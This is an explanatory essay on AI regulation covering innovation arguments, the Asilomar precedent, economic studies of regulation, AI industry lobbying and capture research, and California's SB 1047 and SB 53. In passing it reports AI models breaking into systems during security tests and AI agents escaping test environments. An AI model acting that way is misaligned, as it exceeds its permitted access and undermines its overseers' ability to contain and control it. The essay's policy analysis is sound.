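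By then officials were using similar language. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", a phrase close to Atkinson's. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI too important to "smother in bureaucracy". The investor Peter Thiel went furthest, telling an audience in San Francisco that autumn that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. In January 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained that respected people had done harm by telling stories about the end of the world.

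The anti-science label became harder to apply in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a slower pace of AI development. Whatever their motives, they are unlikely to be opposed to technology.

### Free research, regulated products

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks governments should regulate products that use AI and leave research and development alone. A doctor can use a model to read scans and a criminal can use the same model to commit fraud, so the harm depends on the use. Governments already have rules for medical devices, cars and fraud. To regulate research, lawmakers have to guess at uses that nobody has invented yet, and their rules may block the experiments that would show how to make the technology safe.

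LeCun has compared demanding regulation of superhuman AI to demanding rules in 1925 for airliners that carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have written useful safety rules for a jet engine before anyone had built one.

The comparison is a good one, but it also supports the case for regulation. In 1926 Congress passed a law requiring the government to license pilots and certify aircraft, and the rules expanded as aeroplanes developed. Regulators don't have to foresee inventions like the jet engine when they write early rules, as long as they can revise the rules later.

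In separating research from products, LeCun also assumes that little can go wrong before a sale. The break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during security tests, so a law on products might not have applied to them. Someone can steal a model before its release, and a company can use one internally to speed up its research. If a laboratory publishes a dangerous model's weights as a contribution to science, nobody can recall the copies.

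Scientists in other fields accept limits on research. Universities require approval for experiments on people, and only two laboratories in the world may keep live smallpox virus. LeCun's argument applies well to a professor testing a new idea on a small model, but much less well to a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model it intends to sell, because the company's research is also its product development.

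### Universities and open models

The anti-innovation framing was used most heavily against SB 1047, a California bill. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would hurt universities and open-source developers, who publish their software for others to use and change. Li is a Stanford computer scientist best known for ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern AI boom.

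A large company can hire lawyers to deal with a new law, while a university department usually can't. Academics also depend on models whose weights companies have published. If a developer has to answer for what strangers do with modified copies, it may stop publishing. Researchers who want to look inside a capable model would then need a company's permission, and these include the people who study whether models are safe. A rule meant to protect the public could therefore weaken the independent science that checks on the companies. (This is a different complaint from the one that regulation protects large firms against competitors.)

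A carefully drafted law can avoid burdening academic researchers directly. For example, a law that covers only models costing more than $100 million to train leaves out practically every university. But it can still burden academics indirectly, because the open models most useful to them may come from companies the law covers.

Safety and open science conflict over open weights, which let outsiders study a model but also let them remove its safeguards. A rule that requires lasting control over a model will always be harder on developers who release the weights. A government that wants both could pay for computers on which academics can study powerful models, as Li has long urged.

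Li also runs an AI start-up in which Andreessen's firm has invested, so she has an interest in the outcome. That doesn't make her point about open models any weaker.

### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen's talk of murder makes a serious argument easy to dismiss. Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because they are blamed when a drug they approved harms people, but hardly anyone knows who died because a good drug was delayed. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter American drug rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients. Delaying AI could do more harm than delaying a single drug, because one general model may speed up research on many diseases.

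The same drug rules came after a delay in approval had prevented a disaster. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

A reply to Andreessen in Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine, and raised the lives that AI might end. The first point was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because scientists increasingly use the same general models that companies sell for everything else. Delaying frontier models would therefore delay some medical research too.

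The second question still matters, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, and a rule on testing delays it by three months. The delay leads to 250,000 deaths. Suppose the tests also lower the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people. If they lower it by more than 0.25 percentage points, the rule prevents more deaths than it causes, on average.

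Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% and thinks the tests would prevent a tenth of such disasters will expect the rule to save 500,000 lives. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% will oppose the rule even if the tests are perfect. Both want to save as many people as possible, but they disagree about the size of the risk.

### Rules before proof

The remaining argument is that nobody knows the size of the risk. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and forecasts of one rest partly on theory. Scientists are supposed to wait for evidence, so perhaps lawmakers should too. Rules based on early guesses can stay in force after the guesses have been abandoned. Meanwhile, courts can apply existing laws on negligence and fraud to actual harms, and adapt those laws case by case.

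Experts do disagree sharply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes answers from a survey of AI experts. One respondent thought the techniques behind today's models could never produce general intelligence. Another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out a catastrophe as impossible.

But leading AI scientists disagree about regulation. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both want governments to regulate AI. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio) describes Bengio's many debates with LeCun, whom he calls a friend, and the efforts of "powerful lobbies" against regulation. Bengio and Hinton's support doesn't settle whether AI should be regulated, but nobody can sensibly describe them as opponents of science.

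*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 51 experts, and 98% agreed that developers of very capable AI should assess the risks before releasing it. The same share supported audits by outsiders. The survey was small, and it asked about good practice, so some of these experts may oppose requiring either by law.

Demanding proof can also delay a rule indefinitely. American tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking caused cancer, and an executive at one wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". AI companies are even better placed to delay rules this way, because they own most of the evidence and can keep it confidential, as Anthropic did with much of what METR's evaluators found. For the worst risks, the only conclusive proof would be the catastrophe itself. Governments don't wait for that kind of proof before tracking asteroids,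 even though the chance of an impact that would threaten civilisation is probably below 0.1% per century.

This reply has limits, because if a rule needs no evidence, a government could ban anything that someone can imagine going wrong. A sensible compromise is to ask for more evidence when a rule is more expensive and harder to reverse. A licence or a ban would then need a lot of evidence, while a requirement to test models and report the results would need much less and would produce the evidence that the sceptics say is missing.

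### When biologists stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species into what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread, so Berg postponed the experiment.

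In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and scientists would keep putting off the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines along these lines, with four levels of laboratory containment and a list of forbidden experiments.

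The case counts against the idea that restricting research is anti-science. Leading scientists asked for the restrictions, which applied to laboratory experiments rather than products. The field did well afterwards. Genentech, a biotechnology company founded in 1976, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin for patients in 1982.

Opponents of early rules can also cite Asilomar. The feared epidemics never came, and later research suggested that the worries had been exaggerated. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. But the NIH could loosen its guidelines as the evidence came in, and it began to do so within a few years. Many biologists had fought bills in Congress to put the rules into law, partly because they feared a law would be harder to change. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent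 for early rules that officials can easily revise than for rules written into law.

The biologists' restraint also depended on conditions that are rare in commercial AI. Only a few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the people who ran them knew one another. The government paid for much of the research, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing grants. This came close to regulation for universities, but a company that took no NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines. The NIH, which McGinnis presented as an example of how to support research instead of regulating it, both supported and regulated this research.

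Finally, the scientists had little money at stake. In 1974 nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA, though a researcher who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival. Discipline weakened once there was more to gain. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and started again.

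AI still meets one of these conditions, since only a few companies build frontier models and their leaders know one another well. But these companies pay for the work with private money, so the government has no grants to withdraw and would have to apply pressure in another way, such as through its own contracts or the supply of chips. A company that waits may also lose billions of dollars from customers and investors. The biologists could also name the experiments that worried them and describe a laboratory that would contain the danger. AI developers have no equally reliable way to contain a capable model, as their agents' escapes from test environments have shown.

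### What economists have measured

Economists have tried to measure whether regulation reduces innovation. French labour law makes a good test because it becomes much stricter when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007, using patents to measure innovation. The share of firms with patents rose almost in a straight line with size, but dipped just below 50 employees. A firm with 49 workers has less to gain from an invention if the extra sales would require hiring a 50th, because more regulations apply at 50 employees.

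Because firms just under the line might differ from others in some hidden way, the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's products rose for reasons the firm did not control. In a sample of 20,640 exporting manufacturers, firms generally patented more about two years after demand rose, but those with 45 to 49 employees increased their patenting much less.

Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6% and leave the economy about 2% smaller after twenty years.

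The rules reduced small improvements but had no measurable effect on radical inventions, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the regulatory threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to justify it. Other research on job protection has found mixed results. Aghion and colleagues cite one study that found less radical innovation and no loss of small improvements, and others in which laws against dismissal increased innovation.

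The dip below the threshold is the part of the French study most useful for AI. Many AI rules apply only to developers above a certain size or models above a certain cost, so a developer near the threshold might train a slightly smaller model to stay under it. The leading developers are less likely to do so, since they would have to stop competing for the lead. The 5.7% figure applies poorly to AI because it comes from permanent rules on employment and from firms that had at most 100 workers when they entered the study.

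European data law is a closer comparison because it applies to technology companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018, limits how firms use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue, as INFORMS notes. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young European and American technology firms before and after enforcement began. If investment in the two groups had been following similar trends, a new gap between them would be a fair estimate of the law's effect.

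Venture investment in European technology firms fell relative to investment in American firms after the EU began enforcing the GDPR, its data protection law. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal than in the American comparison. A later analysis, described in a PR Newswire press release, found differences of 26.1% and 33.8%. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found the largest effects among newer firms, firms that relied on data and firms that sold to consumers. It found much smaller effects between the law's passage in 2016 and the start of enforcement.

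Opponents of regulation have made these results sound worse than they are. ITIF (2018) said that venture investment in European technology firms had fallen by more than 50%. The figure seems to come from multiplying the two early estimates, since 82.4% as many deals at 60.4% of the size gives about 50% as much money. But those estimates compare Europe with America, so if American investment was growing, European investment fell by less than 50%. MediaPost also gives a third estimate from the same study, a drop of about 15% ($3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million a week for each country and type of technology).

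The effect was real but may have been partly temporary, because investors often wait to see how officials will enforce a new law before they invest. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors made fewer European deals after May 2018 and relied more on European partners to lead the deals they made. Their data stop in 2019, so they cannot show whether the Americans came back. A drop in deals also doesn't always mean a loss of useful innovation. Some of the firms that went unfunded may have planned to make money from personal data in ways the law was meant to prevent.

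Neither study measures what the rules achieved, such as safer workplaces or better privacy, so neither can show that a rule did more harm than good. They do show that regulation can have a measurable cost and that young or growing firms may bear much of it. The GDPR covers small start-ups as well as large companies, so its costs are more relevant to AI laws that apply to every business using AI than to laws aimed at half a dozen frontier developers.

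## How AI companies influence policy

Lawmakers hear about the costs of regulation partly because companies pay people to tell them. AI companies could gain or lose a lot of money depending on how lawmakers respond. Anthropic is aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion, and Meta spent about $72 billion in 2025 on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. If Meta hoped to earn 10% a year on that money, a rule that delayed the return by one month would cost it $600 million, more than 20 times what it spent on lobbying the federal government in 2025.

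### What the lobbying records show

American companies that lobby the federal government must report their lobbying spending every three months. Most of the totals below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

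| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | up about 8% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | $16.6 million | up nearly 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | up more than 330% |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | up roughly 70% |

Lobbying spending kept growing in 2026. Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Between April and June, the six companies in the table had 324 lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Four years earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had none. The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another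 spike between July and September, when the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The totals include a lot of lobbying unrelated to AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the largest technology companies also lobby on content moderation, privacy, online safety, digital taxes and trade. The filings don't divide the money by subject, so nobody can say exactly how much went to AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025, but that figure may include work on other issues.

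The same records omit much of what companies do to influence AI policy. They cover only the federal government, and they exclude advertising and grants to universities and think tanks. They also exclude election spending. AI companies, executives and investors had given political groups more than $180 million by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). People who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying don't have to register, so most chief executives aren't named in the records, even if they often meet the president. Issue One reports that Zuckerberg, Huang and Andreessen sit on a White House council that advises on AI, and no filing assigns a dollar value to that access.

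In their filings, lobbyists name the subjects they worked on but don't have to say what they asked for. For example, Anthropic reported lobbying on AI safety standards, but a company could report the same thing whether it wanted those standards stricter or looser.

Even allowing for these gaps, the reported amounts are small next to the money at stake. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why American companies spent so little on politics when government decisions were worth so much to them. The reported totals fit at least two explanations. One is that the money achieves little, so companies don't spend more. Another is that influence is cheap, because officials want the information that lobbyists offer and hardly anyone pays to argue the other side.

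### The main channels

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024 for their study of regulatory capture. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

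Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering policymakers towards some problems and solutions and away from others. One worry concerned the companies' own safety rules, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments. A lawmaker who starts from such a document may spend months deciding which tests a company should run, and never ask whether the company should have the final say on releasing the model. Wei and colleagues add that agenda-setting isn't always harmful. Somebody has to write the first draft, and the companies know the most about their models.

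Experts in 13 interviews said AI companies influence policy through advocacy, meaning direct contact with policymakers in lobbying, meetings, hearings and events. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 is a typical example. Axios reports that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials to discuss topics including export controls and cybersecurity. One expert told Wei and colleagues that elected officials more or less have to take such meetings because refusing looks like a snub.

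Companies also work through trade associations, which generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. These associations can make the wishes of a few large companies look like the view of the whole industry. This can suit a company that has publicly called for regulation. Wei and colleagues note that many such companies are much less supportive in private.

In academic capture, which experts raised in 10 interviews, companies influence academics, who then influence policymakers. University researchers often can't afford the computing power to study large models, so they work with companies that can, and may choose questions those companies find useful. One researcher described being at an AI ethics conference with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever had ties to Google DeepMind, a large share had.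 Their criticism suggests that such ties don't reliably make people agree with the company.

Information management (nine interviews) means controlling what policymakers know, usually by withholding information. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed much less about how it had built the model than it had for earlier models. OpenAI cited competition and safety, which are both plausible reasons, but governments that wanted to write rules for such models still had less information to work with.

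The experts disagreed about the importance of the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI, though that may be a coincidence. Some experts expected more such moves once AI laws existed, because the people who wrote the rules would be the most valuable hires.

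The interview counts show how many experts noticed each channel, not how much companies gained by using it. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Whether a policy counts as captured depends on what the public interest requires, and the experts named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. A weak law may look like capture to someone who cares most about safety and like a success to someone who cares most about innovation.

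Some companies have also paid for technical experts to work in government. One interviewee thought that more technical staff made Congress less likely to adopt the most extreme rules, but it is hard to tell whether those staff are protecting the industry or preventing bad laws.

### Counting tactics in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news reports instead of asking experts. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, bribery and "playing victim", and found 249 instances in 100 articles. Two team members read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

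The results depended heavily on which articles the team read. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had put together, and 75 came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who study capture tend to share articles about it, so the Reuters sample is probably the better guide to ordinary news.

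That sample has its own slant, though, because the team kept only articles with certain words in the title, including company names and "antitrust". So it is not very surprising that disregard for existing laws, such as antitrust law, was one of the most common mechanisms.

News reports can show that a tactic exists and how it works. They are a poor guide to how common it is, because a successful private meeting rarely makes the news, while a lawsuit against a large company nearly always does. They also cannot show whether the tactic changed a policy, which Birhane and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure. Their call for policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency goes further than the count justifies.

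The most common argument the team recorded alongside the tactics was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Birhane and colleagues treat these arguments as ways of justifying capture. Sometimes they are, but European data law did reduce venture investment, at least for a while, and an official who repeats a company's argument may have found it convincing.

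Technology companies are major sponsors of the two academic conferences where this study and the one by Wei and colleagues appeared, according to Birhane and colleagues. The sponsors evidently don't keep out all criticism. If their money has an effect, it more likely influences which projects researchers begin.

### What companies tell federal agencies

Before a US federal agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Agencies also invite comments when they are only gathering information. A company could exploit this by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check, a tactic legal scholars call information capture.

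*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of it in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages. The researchers counted the sources that each comment cited and adjusted for its length. The table shows their statistical model's estimates for a comment of typical length.

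| Who commented | Sources cited |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

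The gap is narrower for industry as a whole, because trade associations often speak for the same companies. For comments of the same length, those from trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies rely on informal sources and leave the legal arguments to their associations.

This is the most systematic of the three studies, but it doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence. Comments are only one channel, and a company that can lobby the White House directly has less need to persuade an agency with written evidence. Supplying evidence also isn't the same as having influence, and Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed any rules, since many of the proposals have not led to one.

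Research on other subjects suggests that citations may matter less than who is commenting. Susan Webb Yackee and other political scientists found that businesses influenced final rules more than other commenters did. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, apparently to make their rules easier to defend in court.

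Companies would also cite few sources if they were withholding information. A company has nothing to cite whether it describes unpublished test results in a comment or keeps them to itself. The low number of citations is therefore good evidence against one kind of information capture, in which companies flood an agency with sources, but it provides little evidence about the withholding that experts described to Wei and colleagues.

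### Weak rules, or rules that keep rivals out

The experts mainly feared weak rules or none. Stigler's account of regulation points to the opposite danger, that existing firms will get rules that keep out competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws written for new technologies tend to entrench established companies.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from a California law.

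Sacks had his own financial interests in AI. He had sold some of his best-known holdings, but Issue One reports that he and his investment firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture because the accusers would often benefit if there were no rule at all.

Only three of the interviews in their study mentioned companies using rules against competitors. One expert thought AI developers weren't yet seeking protection from competitors because they hadn't worked out how to make money, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a strong point about companies that train frontier models, but it doesn't apply to a small company that adapts an open model and would have to meet the same requirements.

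The same law can improve safety and give a leading company an advantage over its competitors. Suppose a leading developer already spends $20 million a year on safety tests and a smaller rival spends nothing. A law that requires exactly those tests would cost the rival $20 million a year without adding to the leader's costs or requiring it to become any safer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. The law could still be good if the rival's untested models are dangerous.

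A company's private requests to policymakers would best show whether it wants protection from rivals or weak rules. A company that wants protection would resist exemptions for small developers and favour requirements it already meets. One that wants weak rules would try to narrow their definitions and reduce their penalties. Draft amendments and emails would reveal this far better than total lobbying spending, but the public usually sees them only after a leak or a records request.

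The reactions of other companies are easier to observe. If a law protects the leading companies, they should support it while smaller competitors oppose it. If the law is merely weak, companies of all sizes should be fairly content, and public-interest groups should be the ones complaining. This test can mislead, because one of the industry tactics that Birhane and colleagues list is recruiting small companies to oppose a policy. Share prices are another clue, since the leaders' shares should rise when a rule that keeps out competitors becomes more likely to pass. Stronger evidence comes only after the law takes effect, when economists can check whether fewer new companies enter the market.

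At the federal level, the evidence so far fits the fear that companies will keep rules weak better than the fear that they will use rules to keep rivals out. Congress has passed no binding safety law for frontier developers, and trade associations have generally lobbied against one. Lobbying may not be the reason, though, because Congress also struggles to pass laws on many subjects that no industry is fighting over.

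### Safety work as a substitute for law

A company can also weaken regulation by doing safety work. According to Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, if officials accept a developer's own test for dangerous abilities as the standard, the developer can truthfully report that its models pass, even though it chose the questions.

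If Yew and Judge are right, a company's sincerity matters less than Sacks's accusation implies. Even if Anthropic's leaders believe everything they say about the risks, their safety framework could still give lawmakers a reason not to act. But lawmakers can hardly write a sensible testing requirement until somebody has developed the tests, so voluntary standards aren't by themselves evidence of a plan to avoid regulation.

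A company's response is more revealing when a legislature proposes to make the company's own promises enforceable. If the company supports the bill, it gives up some of its freedom to change those promises later. If it opposes the bill and cites its voluntary framework as the reason, it is using safety work in the way Yew and Judge describe.

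## Three state safety bills in California and New York

Congress has passed no safety law for frontier developers, so most American attempts to regulate them have come from the states. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A milder bill by the same senator, SB 53, became law a year later. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included several of SB 1047's strict rules. The governor then had most of its text replaced with language from SB 53. The history of these three bills shows how companies respond when lawmakers try to make safety promises enforceable.

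### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Few if any models on the market at the time were that large. The bill also covered companies that adapted such a model, but only if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

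The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere did not count.

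Before training a model, a developer had to have safeguards against theft, a way to shut the model down, and a published safety protocol with trade secrets removed. The protocol had to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests.

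If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

From 2026, each developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit. A senior officer would have had to sign a statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

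The largest fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. But the attorney general could seek these fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a company had only failed to publish its protocol, the main remedy was a court order.

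### The campaign against the bill

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, opposed SB 1047. So did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents argued that the bill would drive developers out of the state, discourage companies from publishing open models and hold back science, and that Congress should set safety rules for AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, along with more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

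Some investors wrongly warned that the bill could send developers to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Early versions did require developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury, which is a crime. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in July 2024 that the claim was wrong, and he removed the perjury clause the following month. The final text provides only civil remedies for violations by developers, such as fines, damages and court orders.

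Other objections had more merit. The bill required developers to write their testing procedures before training began, when nobody could be sure what the model would be able to do. It held them only to "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, but in 2024 there was little agreement about what careful testing of a frontier model involved, so a company could have followed its own protocol and still lost in court.

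Critics of the bill were partly right about open models. The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, so the objection that no company could promise to shut down a model strangers had downloaded did not apply. But the developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent some modified copies from causing critical harm, which is difficult once the weights are public. The clause defining those copies was also badly drafted. Read literally, it covered a retrained copy only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, although the drafters seem to have meant to cover copies that cost less to retrain.

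The $100 million threshold would also probably have become less effective over time. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $300 million in the first year would cost $100 million in the second and about $33 million in the third. A new developer could soon build an equally dangerous model without being covered by the bill. The bill let a state agency change the computing power threshold, but the dollar threshold could rise only with inflation.

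### Anthropic's change of position

Wiener changed the bill considerably between spring and August. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, describes a version that would have set up a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments, objecting to the new agency and to penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred.

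In August Wiener removed the agency from the bill, leaving a nine-member board with a much smaller role, and limited the fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. Dario Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

Anthropic had good arguments for its amendments. A new agency might have written detailed rules for a technology it barely understood. But fining companies only after harm works poorly for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, since the fine would come too late to help the victims and the company might not have enough money left to pay it.

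### Polls and the veto

Both chambers passed SB 1047 by about three to one, and most polls found that the public supported it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 59% of Californians supported the bill in July and 70% in late August. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against.

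The polls' wording explains much of the difference. The Chamber warned in its question of fines on small start-ups that failed to follow orders from "state bureaucrats", though hardly any small start-up could have afforded to train a covered model. The bill's supporters stressed safety testing in their questions. Few voters had read the bill, which was more than 20 pages long, so these polls mainly show that Californians liked the idea of testing powerful AI and disliked that of bureaucrats fining small businesses.

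Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings or for important decisions, and so would have applied strict standards even to basic uses. But he rejected the argument that California should wait for a catastrophe or for Congress to act before regulating AI.

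Newsom's point about size was reasonable, but it can't have been decisive, because the law he signed a year later also picks out models by the computing power used to train them and ignores where people use them. That law exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, which makes it narrower than the bill he vetoed. His worry about the burden on developers, which the companies shared, fits both decisions better.

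### SB 53, a law about disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, to recommend an approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around it. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office presented the law as protecting the public and encouraging innovation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

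Most of the law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires them to do the following:

- Publish a safety framework and comply with it.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the involvement of outside evaluators.
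- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

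The law also forbids retaliation against employees who warn of catastrophic dangers or violations, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

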